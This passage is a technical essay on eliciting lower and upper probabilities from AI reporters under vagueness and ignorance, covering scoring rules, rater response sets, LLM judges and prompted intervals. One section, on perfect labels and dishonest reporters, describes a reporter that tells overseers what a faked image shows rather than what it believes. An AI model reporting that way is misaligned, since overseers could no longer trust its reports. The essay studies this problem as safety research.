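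But it often does lead to the same choice. Suppose his set runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If the organiser averages the two ends, she covers half the seats, as she would if he had reported exactly 0.5. If she guards against the worst case, she covers half the seats for any range that includes 0.5, even "0 to 1". Singh and colleagues prove that such ties are unavoidable for any known rule that respects unanimity. A rule respects unanimity if it never ranks one option below another that is no better on any function.

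They restore strict honesty by having the organiser choose the rule at random after she gets the report. The forecaster knows only how likely each rule is. In the simplest version, she draws a weight between 0 and 1, gives that weight to the lower end of the range and the rest to the upper end, and acts on the weighted average. If the reported ends differ from the true ones by d₁ and d₂, and every weight is equally likely, the forecaster expects the organiser to lose an extra

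(d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²)/3,

which is 0 only if both ends are honest. The table gives the extra loss for a forecaster whose true range is 0.4 to 0.6.

| Report | Average of the ends | Worst case | Random weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 |

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because honesty now has to be best for the forecaster only on average over the organiser's possible rules, rather than on every function in his set.

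Singh and colleagues count a report as honest if it has the same convex hull as the forecaster's true set. The set containing only 0 and 1, which represents the half-replaced chair, has the same convex hull as the vacuous set, which represents total ignorance. Their scheme therefore gives a forecaster no reason to report one rather than the other.

Schervish and colleagues do distinguish them, by using an ordinary strictly proper rule for single numbers and asking which forecasts a person would find acceptable. If the person accepts a forecast whenever it has the best expected score under at least one probability function in the set (Levi's E-admissibility), the acceptable forecasts are exactly the members of the set, including any gaps. For the half-replaced chair they are 0 and 1, and for total ignorance they are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Under maximality the gaps disappear, and we get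 the convex hull again. Maximin leaves one number, which depends on the scoring rule but is the same for both cases. It is 0.5 under the Brier score and about 0.58 under another strictly proper rule that they describe.

This method does not penalize someone for leaving acceptable forecasts off the list, so it is better suited to questioning a cooperative person than to training a network.

### What the random draw would teach a network

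Singh and colleagues leave applications in machine learning for future research. Their scheme would be hard to use for ordinary training, because it relies on a forecaster who already has a credal set and uses it, together with the organiser's weight, to judge what each report is worth. A training algorithm only compares the network's answers with what happened.

Suppose it rains on half of the days that look alike to a network. Each day, the network reports a lower and an upper number, and the trainer draws a random weight and uses it to average the two. The penalty is the squared difference between this weighted average and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is then 0.25 plus the average squared distance between the weighted average and 0.5. This is lowest when both reported numbers are 0.5, because any gap between them moves some of the weighted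 averages away from 0.5. The rule gives an honest forecaster a reason to reveal a set he already has, but a network trained with it will learn to report a single number, the true frequency of rain, whatever that frequency is.

### One label for each precisification

All these results assume that the claim turns out to be either true or false. This assumption holds for rain but not for the half-replaced chair. If we know the right answer on each precisification, we can score each function separately, and the impossibility doesn't arise.

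Suppose each training example has k labels, y₁ to yₖ, one for each precisification, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reporter gives k probabilities, q₁ to qₖ, and its penalty is the sum of the k Brier scores. If its true probabilities are p₁ to pₖ, the expected penalty is

the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (qᵢ − pᵢ)² over all k precisifications.

Each term is lowest when qᵢ = pᵢ, so the total is lowest only if the forecaster reports every probability honestly. This holds even if the labels are correlated, as they are when precisifications are nested, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. We could also give some precisifications more weight than others without changing the best report.

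The earlier contradiction came from judging a range and a single number by the same probability and the same outcome. Here each number has its own outcome. If the reporter's probabilities for "same chair" are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the reporter has no reason to judge the whole list by 0.7, which is its probability only on the middle precisification. The argument from dimensions also fails, because it assumes that the penalty depends on the report and one truth value, and here there are three.

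For the earlier chair with four possible histories, an honest reporter expects a penalty of 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.55. A reporter who gives the average, 0.7, on all three precisifications expects 0.63. The penalty also separates vagueness from ignorance, as the next table shows for two chairs. The first is known to be half replaced, so its labels are no, no and yes. The second is equally likely to be untouched or a thief's copy, so its labels are all yes or all no.

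| Report (strict, middle, loose) | Expected penalty, half-replaced chair | Expected penalty, possible theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Compound claims need no further labels. If we know whether chairs A and B each count as "the same chair" on the strict precisification, we also know whether "B is the same chair and A is not" is true on it. We can also tell from these labels whether the precisifications disagree, so an ordinary Brier score can train the reporter to give the probability of disagreement too. An overseer needs that probability in cases such as the two chairs and the coin toss, where every function gives 0.5.

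The method elicits only the part of a set that comes from vagueness. Suppose the reporter's evidence supports nothing better than "0.4 to 0.6" on the strict meaning. That meaning still has only one label, so the impossibility theorems apply to this range just as they apply to a range for whether it will rain. The reporter will learn to give a single number for each meaning.

The trainer also needs to keep each number matched to its meaning. Suppose the trainer had only one label per chair and scored the set by whichever member came closest to it. A reporter that always answered "0 and 1" would then get a perfect score. If the trainer instead applied the one label to all three numbers without recording which meaning the labeller used, the reporter would learn an average of the labels. For the half-replaced chair, if a third of the labellers used the loose meaning, it would learn to give 1/3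 on every precisification.

The trainer therefore needs a label for every precisification in use. For chairs this may be easy, since a carpenter who records the share of original parts settles all three labels at once. It is much harder for "alive" or "healthy", where each precisification may require a different examination. The trainer can leave missing labels out of the sum, but only if labels go missing independently of the answer. Suppose half of all chairs meet the strict standard and the trainer loses half of the negative strict labels. The reporter will learn a strict probability of 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, instead of 0.5.

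### Penalising only unambiguous mistakes

ARC's test, used as a penalty, is more lenient because it applies only to answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative. If this means worse on every precisification, no probability the reporter gives about the half-replaced chair is penalized. For example, moving from 0.3 to 0.2 improves the Brier score on the strict meaning and worsens it on the loose one, so neither number is worse on both. This penalty therefore allows the whole convex hull, as maximality did for Schervish and colleagues.

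This means nobody has to list the precisifications or label each one, because it is enough to recognise that a case is borderline. The trainer also never punishes a reporter for using an acceptable meaning that differs from the labeller's.

But the penalty leaves borderline answers untrained, so it would not correct a confident "yes" about the half-replaced chair or encourage a warning that the case is borderline.

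The effect extends to cases where the reporter is unsure of the facts. Suppose the trainer applies the forgiving penalty by dropping every example that turns out to be borderline. Of the chair's four histories, only "untouched" (probability 0.5) and "wholly replaced" (0.1) still count. A reporter that can't tell the histories apart will learn to answer 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. This is the probability that it is the same chair given that the question has a determinate answer, which is also the fair price of a bet that the seller refunds in borderline cases. An overseer can't interpret the figure without knowing how the trainer handled borderline examples, and can't tell from it that there was a 40% chance the case was borderline.

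A trainer could combine the two penalties by scoring each precisification separately where labels exist and using the forgiving penalty elsewhere. The reporter would then have some training in giving different answers for different meanings before it encountered an unlabelled borderline case.

### Perfect labels and dishonest reporters

A strictly proper penalty makes honest answers best only on the cases that the trainer scores. So even with a label for every meaning, ARC's worry remains that a reporter might give the answer a human viewer would believe. If a faked picture shows an untouched chair while the real one is half replaced, such a reporter answers "yes" on all three meanings, while an honest one answers "no, no, yes".

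In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that this problem has no complete solution of the usual kind. No feedback-based training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. The diagrams let them distinguish variables that a human can observe from latent ones, which the human can't, and define honesty as accurately reporting what the system believes.

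Correct labels for every precisification are still feedback on behaviour, so the theorem applies to them. The theorem does not rule out methods that also examine what happens inside the network. Ordinary training may still often produce an honest reporter, because the theorem rules out only a guarantee that it will. A trainer can make this more likely by including some chairs whose cameras someone has deliberately tampered with, provided that the labeller has inspected the real chairs.

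## Raters who accept more than one label: data for training sets

Scoring each precisification separately requires labels for every meaning, which most datasets lack. Usually several raters answer the same loosely worded question, such as "Is this comment toxic?", and nobody records what each took "toxic" to mean.

Suppose a reader posts the comment "Only an idiot would vote for this budget" on a newspaper's website, addressing nobody in particular. Of 100 raters, 50 call the comment toxic and 50 don't.

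### How a split vote becomes 0.5

The average Brier penalty over these 100 labels is lowest if the network gives "toxic" a probability of 0.5, as with rain that falls on half of all days. Engineers more often use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's label. If the network gives "toxic" a probability of q, its average log loss is −0.5 ln q − 0.5 ln(1 − q). The slope is −0.5/q + 0.5/(1 − q), which is 0 only at q = 0.5, so the average log loss is also lowest there.

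Both penalties therefore train the network to answer 0.5, as they would for the toss of a fair coin. They are working as intended, because half of all raters say yes. But the network has learned only to predict what a randomly chosen rater will say, so its answer can't show whether the comment is borderline.

Keeping only the majority's label loses even more information. Wang and Chau (2026) point out in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* that unanimous raters and sharply divided ones may then produce the same label.

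### Letting raters mark both labels

Another option is to ask each rater to mark every label that a reasonable reading allows. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the marked labels a response set and the usual single answer a forced choice. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both.

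If raters who accept both labels pick each equally often when forced to choose, all three groups in the table split evenly between the two labels.

| Only yes | Only no | Both | "Yes" when forced to choose | Lower and upper numbers for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 35% | 35% | 30% | 50% | 0.35 and 0.65 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 and 1 |

The lower number is the share of raters who accept only "yes", and the upper number is the share who accept "yes", either alone or along with "no". Together they form a belief function, like the ones that described Sam's hair. The weight of each "both" answer goes to the pair "toxic or not toxic".

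Guerdan and colleagues prove that we can't recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several options seem right. Adding a "maybe" option solves the problem if raters know to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

The form also has to make clear what "both" means. A rater who can see only half of a comment might mark both labels, and the overseer would again be unable to tell a borderline case, like Harry, from missing information, as with the stranger in the hat. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that people who label scanned documents record "missing", "illegible" and "not applicable" as separate states. If a field is irreducibly ambiguous, its label should be a set or an explicit "ambiguous" instead of a made-up single value. A toxicity form could likewise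 have separate boxes for "both are reasonable" and "I need more context".

Response sets still don't record which definition supports which label, so they lose the connections between comments, just as separate ranges lost the connection between chairs A and B. Keeping those connections requires labels for each definition.

### How forced choice picks the wrong judge

Many companies now use a language model as a "judge" to rate the outputs of other AI systems. They usually choose the judge that agrees best with human raters, and those raters have usually had to choose exactly one option.

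Comparing judges with human raters by their forced choices can favor the wrong judge. Suppose all the human raters find both labels reasonable for a comment but pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. Judge A also accepts both labels but picks "toxic" when it has to choose, while judge B accepts only "not toxic". B agrees with all the humans' forced choices and A with none, but only A matches their response sets. A website that wants to remove everything that is toxic on some reasonable reading should use A.

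Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 tasks that involved rating properties such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. They used eight commercial language models as judges, and each model rated every item ten times in each format. They then compared the judge that ranked first on each measure of agreement with the judge that did best at two practical tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property is.

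On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight when the models were scored against forced-choice ratings. When they were scored against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's. On a task about the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best choice. That mistake added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the final conference version, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that forced choice selected judges that performed up to 31% worse.

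These models are old now, but a more capable judge could still break ties differently from people. A bigger reservation is that the datasets contained only forced choices from the human raters, not response sets. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how many of the raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the middle row of the table, this share is 15 out of 50, or 0.3. They tried a range of values based on the judges' own shares, which varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.53 on fluency. At values up to about 0.2 or 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the whole spread of human ratings with the judge's answers, did almost as well as response sets. The 30% figure therefore shows how much harm forced choice can do, but we would need real response sets to know how much it usually does.

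In simulations, a sample of 100 pairs of ratings, each a forced choice and a response set, was enough to correct the remaining forced choices almost as well as complete data would.

### Credal sets learned from several labels per item

Other researchers keep the forced choices but train a model to output a credal set. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, start with items that many people have labelled and treat the share of raters who chose each label as a probability distribution. Their method has three steps:

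- train a network to predict the distribution for each item;
- on items kept out of training, measure how far each prediction is from the raters' actual distribution;
- for a new item, report every distribution within a cutoff distance of the prediction.

With 500 held-out items and a promised coverage of 80%, the cutoff is the 401st smallest distance. If the cutoff is 0.15 and the network predicts that half of raters will call a comment toxic, the set runs from 0.35 to 0.65. If a new item comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its set has at least an 80% chance of containing the item's distribution. This holds even when the network is bad, although the sets are then large.

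They tested this on 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people read each pair of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On average, the sets contained the raters' distribution at least as often as guaranteed. Their size depended heavily on how the researchers measured distance. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman drinking from a glass in a bar and the second says that she is drinking water. At 80% coverage, five measures gave sets for this pair that contained between 6% and 36% of all possible distributions.

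The guarantee applies to the shares among the people who labeled an item, which may differ from the shares among all possible raters. Javanmardi and colleagues tested the effect of this difference on artificial data with known distributions. The sets nearly always achieved the promised coverage of the true distribution, even with one label per item, and became smaller with more labels.

In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) derive a set of probabilities from a single trained network. They raise or lower the network's score for one label on all items until the training data become, say, less than a tenth as probable as before. The label's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability it reaches. The method requires no retraining, so it works for large models, but it doesn't guarantee that the set contains the raters' distribution.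 They measure how often it does, and how wide the ranges must be, on ChaosNLI and on CIFAR-10H, a collection of photographs with about 50 labels each.

Wang and Chau also use sets as training targets. They take the share of raters who chose the most popular label as that label's minimum probability and leave the remaining probability unassigned, so if 80% of raters say "toxic", the target is every probability of "toxic" from 0.8 to 1. They train a network with two outputs, one to minimise the highest loss over the probabilities in the target and the other to minimise the lowest, and the model reports the range between the outputs. On CIFAR-10H this model classified 87.0% of the photographs correctly, the same as a group of five networks, and its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the group. Wang and Chau prove a bound on the error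 of the average of the two outputs, assuming that every target contains the true distribution. They leave open how often the reported range contains the true distribution.

These targets have a weakness when the vote is evenly split, because a fixed rule then has to decide which label counts as the most popular. If the rule picks "toxic", the target is 0.5 to 1. The cautious output then does best at 0.5 and the optimistic one at 1, so the overseer reads "0.5 to 1". If the rule picks "not toxic", the overseer reads "0 to 0.5" for the same comment.

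A more general problem is that the sets from Javanmardi's and Hofman's methods describe uncertainty about what share of raters will say yes, and more data reduces that uncertainty. Suppose a network's only information about the budget comment is ten labels, five of each kind. With a limit of one tenth, Hofman's range is the values of q for which (4q(1 − q))⁵ is at least 0.1, or about 0.20 to 0.80. With 1,000 evenly split labels, the exponent is 500 and the range is about 0.47 to 0.53. As labels accumulate, the set narrows toward 0.5, which again fails to distinguish the borderline comment from a fair coin.

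*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) converts the credal set into a set of labels, but this doesn't distinguish an evenly split comment from a fair coin. To be right 90% of the time about either, a forecaster has to list both outcomes.

### Four reasons for a split vote

Raters may disagree because they make mistakes, lack information, have different values, or make a vague term precise in different ways. Only the last reflects indeterminacy in the sense that matters here.

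Mistakes alone can produce a wide set. In *Structured Credal Learning* (2026), a paper on learning from uncertain labels, the set for raters who make only random errors is as wide as the largest rate of disagreement between any two of them. If one rater is wrong 10% of the time and another 30%, they disagree on 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of items, even if every item has a clear answer.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a reclaimed slur as an example of missing information, because whether it is hate speech can depend on who wrote it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls this problem ambiguity and distinguishes it from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined.

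The causes can also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts them into causes from the data, the task and the raters, and notes that people from different groups may interpret an unclear sentence in systematically different ways.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends that organisers retrain or remove raters who don't follow the instructions, and improve instructions that don't determine the answer. When a word is vague, improving the instructions usually means choosing one precise meaning for it. The raters then agree, but the data no longer show that other meanings were acceptable.

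A designer can give different written definitions to separate groups of raters. One group might count a comment as toxic only if it attacks someone taking part in the discussion, and another if it contains any insult. Suppose 4% of the first group and 96% of the second call the budget comment toxic. Pooling two equal groups would give 50%, but keeping them separate gives a label for each meaning, which scoring by precisification requires. The designer should assign raters to groups at random, because people who chose their own definition might also differ in their values.

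Combining this design with two others helps to separate the four causes.

| Cause of the split | Ask the same raters again | Supply the missing context | Give groups different definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | many answers change | still split | every group still split |
| Missing information | few answers change | mostly agree | every group still split |
| Different values | few answers change | still split | groups still split if the definitions use words like "offensive" |
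| Different precisifications | few answers change, unless raters accept both labels | still split | each group agrees, but the groups differ |

A rater who accepts both labels may pick one at random each time and look careless, so it is best to also ask raters for response sets, which list every label they accept.

Values and precisifications are the hardest to separate, because people often prefer a definition of "toxic" for moral reasons. A designer could have every rater apply both definitions and then say which one the website ought to use. If the raters agree about what each definition implies but not about which to adopt, their remaining dispute is probably about values. Somebody with the authority to make the website's rule then has to decide, because an overseer can't settle that dispute by looking up what the rule was supposed to mean.

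Raters can also classify their own disagreements. The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed one another's labels and classified each difference as an error, as "orthogonal" or as subjective. A difference was orthogonal if both labels were correct at once, and subjective if the raters still disagreed but recognised that the other label rested on a valid understanding of the comment and the instructions. Before the review, their answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal labels as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective.

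### When votes and vagueness come apart

Disagreement among raters is still only a proxy for indeterminacy. People may disagree about where a snake's tail begins even though the question has an answer. They may also agree about a question that has no determinate answer. For example, if 100 raters follow a rule in their training manual to label every borderline comment "not toxic", they will be unanimous, and a reporter trained on their labels will not indicate that these cases are indeterminate.

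The best reply is that raters are better placed to judge meanings than most other facts. The way competent speakers use "toxic" does much to determine which precisifications are acceptable, whereas people's guesses about a coin toss have no effect on how the coin lands. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) takes a similar view of sentence pairs like those in ChaosNLI. It treats disagreement as a sign that several interpretations coexist and argues that models should learn them.

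On this view, the number of votes on each side matters less than whether raters accept labels they didn't choose. Someone who guessed wrongly about the snake will withdraw the guess after seeing its ribs. If people who have read the whole discussion still accept both labels for the budget comment, and can say which definition supports each, ignorance is a poor explanation for why they accept both.

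This reply doesn't deal with the unanimous raters. A designer could show the same comments to people who have never seen the manual, and either collect response sets or supply several definitions. But somebody has to write those definitions, and a comment that gets the same label under all of them may still be borderline under an acceptable meaning that nobody thought to include.

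## Language models asked for lower and upper probabilities

England and Wales hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, so "Which country hosted it?" has two defensible answers. A language model that gives each country a probability of 0.5 may be treating the two answers as equally good, or it may have no information about the location. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to argue that models should report lower and upper probabilities. A narrow range around 0.5 for each country would then mean that both answers are equally plausible, and a wide range would mean that the model lacks information.

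Their method asks for the numbers in the prompt, the text that a user sends to the model, so it needs no training or new labels. Two of the researchers, Muandet and Chau, also worked on the proof that no ordinary scoring rule can reward honest ranges. That result doesn't apply to a prompt, because a prompt doesn't reward or penalise answers. But for the same reason it can't make the answers honest, so we have to judge the numbers by how useful they are.

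### Four prompts and their scores

Yang and colleagues ask for four kinds of numbers.

- Betting prices: the model states the most it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if a given answer is correct. The prompt tells it to consider other reasonable readings of the question and the chance that several answers are equally correct. The prices must add up to exactly $1.
- Probability intervals: for each answer, the model gives the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. This prompt doesn't mention different readings.
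- Pooled runs: several models, or several runs of one model, each give a single probability for every answer. The lowest and highest become the lower and upper probabilities.
- Possibility values: the model rates each answer from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully plausible), and also rates "some other answer". The ratings needn't add up to 1.

If the question has no list of options, the model first lists every answer that could be correct on some reasonable reading. A program then checks the prices and intervals and repeats the request until they pass. The prices must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the lower probabilities must add up to no more than 1.

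The score for betting prices is their entropy, which measures how widely they are spread across the answers. It is 0 if one answer gets the whole dollar and 1 bit if two answers get 50 cents each. The score for ranges is the largest gap between the upper and lower probabilities of any claim about the answer, including claims such as "It was England or Wales". Ten possible answers produce about a thousand such claims, so the researchers use an upper bound on the largest gap instead.

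To see where the bound comes from, take any group of answers. The lower probability that the right answer is in the group is at least the sum of its members' lower probabilities. By the same reasoning, the upper probability is at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers outside the group. So

largest gap ≤ 1 − sum of all the lower probabilities.

If England has a lower probability of 0.4, Wales 0.3 and every other country 0, the imprecision is at most 0.3. For possibility values, the score is the second-highest value divided by the highest.

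These rules assume that exactly one answer is correct, which is false for the cricket question if both countries count as correct. Both tickets would then pay $1, so their prices should add up to $2, but the model has to price each at 50 cents. A model that is certain both answers are correct should give each a lower probability of 1, but the check would reject that. It would accept "0.5 to 1" for each country, and the bound would then put the imprecision at 0, even though both ranges have a width of 0.5.

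### Shifted letters and random lower case

To test whether the scores measure different things, Yang and colleagues designed a task in which they could control two kinds of uncertainty. A rule replaces each letter of a word with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and then rotates the letters by one place. Each letter of the result changes to lower case with probability p. The model has to infer the rule from worked examples and apply it to a new word. Case does not affect whether its answer counts as correct.

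The researchers first kept the number of examples at 80 and raised p from 0 to 0.5. They ran GPT-5-mini 25 times at each value of p, five times on each of five sets of examples. The entropy of the betting prices and the doubt the model expressed when simply asked how confident it was both rose roughly linearly with p. The imprecision scores hardly changed, except for the one based on possibility values, which moved somewhat.

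They then kept p at 0.25 and varied the number of examples up to 80. The model made fewer mistakes as it saw more examples, and the width of its intervals closely followed its error rate. Its plainly stated confidence stayed too low. In another test, three small models gave probabilities for the same list of answers. The gap between their highest and lowest probabilities separated correct answers from incorrect ones much better than their average did.

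Yang and colleagues take p to represent ambiguity and the number of examples to represent knowledge. On that reading, the spread of a single distribution measures ambiguity, and the width of a range measures ignorance.

### Two opposite uses of width

In a set with one probability function per precisification, width represents indeterminacy. The range for the half-replaced chair is 0 to 1 even though there is nothing left to find out. Under Yang and colleagues' convention, by contrast, that range would mean the model knew nothing about the chair, and the indeterminacy should appear as a spread of betting prices between "yes" and "no".

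Width stayed flat as "ambiguity" rose in the letter experiment, but this does not favour their convention, because random lower case is not indeterminacy. Whether a letter changes case is a matter of chance, like the coin under the cup. If p is 0.25, a four-letter result stays entirely in capitals with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, whatever anyone means by the words in the question. Every function in a set built from precisifications would give that probability, so the set's width would stay flat too. The marking also ignores case, so the noise does not affect which answers are correct.

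A small change to the task would make the two conventions give different results. Suppose the question is whether a four-letter answer is still "correct" when written in all capitals, and nobody has said whether the case must match. "Correct" then has two precisifications.

| p | Case must match | Case doesn't matter | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.94 |

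The range now widens as the noise increases, even for a model that has been given enough examples to learn both the rule and the value of p.

Much of the conflict is about labelling. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures ambiguity in the same direction as the precisification proposal. Its method, one of the rivals in the 2026 tests, has a model write several clarifications of a question and answer each one. The entropy of the averaged answers is the sum of the disagreement between clarifications, which the paper attributes to ambiguity, and the average entropy within each clarification, which it attributes mainly to the model's lack of knowledge.

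For the half-replaced chair, the strict, middle and loose precisifications give probabilities of 0, 0 and 1. With equal weights, the total entropy is 0.92 bits, all of it from disagreement between the precisifications. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, none of it from disagreement. The formula therefore distinguishes the chair from the coin, which the entropy of betting prices cannot do if the prices are 50 cents each in both cases.

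An older method uses almost the same formula with separately trained models in place of clarifications, so disagreement between the models indicates ignorance rather than ambiguity. Hou and colleagues point out that the two kinds of uncertainty are therefore reversed in the formula. The formula measures only how much the members of a collection disagree, and how to interpret that disagreement depends on whether the members are readings of a question or guesses at a fact.

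Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, draw a similar distinction for sets in general. A set can be the thing we want to describe, like the members of a string quartet, or it can represent incomplete knowledge about one thing, like a list of suspects when there was only one thief. The functions for different precisifications are more like the quartet, whereas Yang and colleagues' intervals are more like the list of suspects.

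Even researchers who study only ignorance disagree about what a split between 0 and 1 means. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has ruled out every probability for a yes-or-no outcome except 0 and 1. Its ignorance is as large as possible if we measure it by how much the remaining candidates disagree, but close to zero if we measure it by how many remain. They also doubt that a model can never reduce uncertainty caused by ambiguity, since a chatbot can ask the user what they meant.

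Part of the conflict does concern theory, because a model needs weights for the different readings to name a single price for each answer. For the cricket question, it can estimate the weights from what people usually mean, as the reporter did with the guard's remark. But for the half-replaced chair, it has as much trouble finding weights as any other averaging method, and relabelling the scores doesn't help.

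### Errors and ambiguity in real questions

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, on three sets of questions. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with one right answer each, while AmbigQA and MAQA have open questions, some with several accepted answers. The researchers sampled 200 questions from each set and repeated every test five times.

The table shows how well each method detected errors on questions with one accepted answer. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In "best of four", the model gives four answers with probabilities and the researchers use only the first.

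| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Best of four | Intervals | Pooled runs | Possibility values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.681 |
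| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.678 |

Intervals had the best average rank. With Gemini they beat plainly stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.05, a useful gain for a change of wording that takes little extra computation. With GPT-5 the differences were between −0.004 and 0.013, less than the usual variation between repeats. Pooled runs were best for GPT-5 on all three datasets but did worse than stated confidence for Gemini on AmbigQA.

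The betting prices were better than three rival methods at telling questions with several accepted answers from questions with one. This is not quite the same as detecting ambiguity, because a question can need several answers without being ambiguous. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) deliberately wrote such questions for *MAQA*. One asks who the judges were in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, and the answer is Simon Cowell, Piers Morgan and Amanda Holden. If a model spreads its prices equally over the three, their entropy is 1.58 bits, which is higher than for the cricket question even though the question about the judges is clear.

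One rival method asks the model how likely the question is to be ambiguous. It did poorly on MAQA, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a single overall judgement isn't enough. But their test would mark a model wrong for correctly saying that the question about the judges was unambiguous.

AmbigQA is closer to what we need. One of its examples, quoted by Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, is the question of which type of rock is most common in the Earth's crust. The answer is granite if we mean the continents and mafic rock if we mean the ocean floor. Most questions of this kind are ambiguous rather than vague, because the person asking could say which they meant.

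Staliūnaitė and colleagues find that uncertainty scores predict errors less well when a question has several plausible answers. Yang and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the betting-price score by an imprecision score, and the product detects errors on AmbigQA better than the methods they compare it with. But they accept only one reference answer for each question. If the reference answer to the rock question is granite, "mafic rock" counts as an error, so the product partly predicts that the model will interpret the question differently from the person who wrote the reference answer.

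They also compared the scores with how often questions and answers appear together in a large collection of text. When they ranked MAQA questions by the spread of those frequencies, the betting prices gave the same order for 73% of pairs of questions, compared with 66% for the entropy of the model's predictions and 52% for the clarification method. This is good evidence that the prices follow what people write. But as with raters' votes, an answer that is more common in text isn't necessarily more correct.

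Finally, Yang and colleagues compared the answers the models chose on AmbigQA with those that different decision rules would choose. The rule that matched most often was maximin, which here means picking the answer with the highest lower probability. Maximax, which uses the upper probabilities, and two rules based on single probabilities matched less often.

This is weaker evidence of caution than it sounds. If one answer has a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and another has 0.2 to 0.4, maximin and maximax both choose the first. They disagree only when one range lies inside the other, as 0.4 to 0.5 lies inside 0.3 to 0.7. The rules based on single probabilities also used numbers from different prompts, so some of their mismatches may come from the prompts rather than the rules. A model's lower probabilities fit its choices well, but the model may choose its answers in some other way.

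### A prompt with one probability per definition

None of the four prompts tests the precisification proposal, because each asks for numbers that combine different readings or leaves the readings out. A direct test would have three steps:

- ask the model to list acceptable definitions of the vague phrase, each exact enough to settle every case;
- in a fresh conversation for each definition, ask for the lower and upper probabilities that the case meets it;
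- report each range next to its definition, without merging the ranges.

If it works, the answers should distinguish three chairs that a single probability of 0.5 might describe equally well.

| What the prompt says about the chair | Strict, middle and loose definitions | Gap between definitions | Width within each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has replaced exactly half its parts | 0, 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
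| A fair coin decided whether a thief swapped it for a copy | 0.5 on each | 0 | 0 |
| A thief may have swapped it for a copy, with no evidence either way | 0 to 1 on each | 0 | 1 |

Researchers could then vary the share of replaced parts and the quality of the evidence separately, as Yang and colleagues varied the noise and the number of examples. Better evidence should narrow the range within each definition, but it should not close the gap between definitions for a chair that really is half replaced. They could also try the original interval prompt on the same chairs. That prompt does not specify what the interval's width should represent, so a model could reasonably answer either "0.5 to 0.5" or "0 to 1" about the half-replaced chair.

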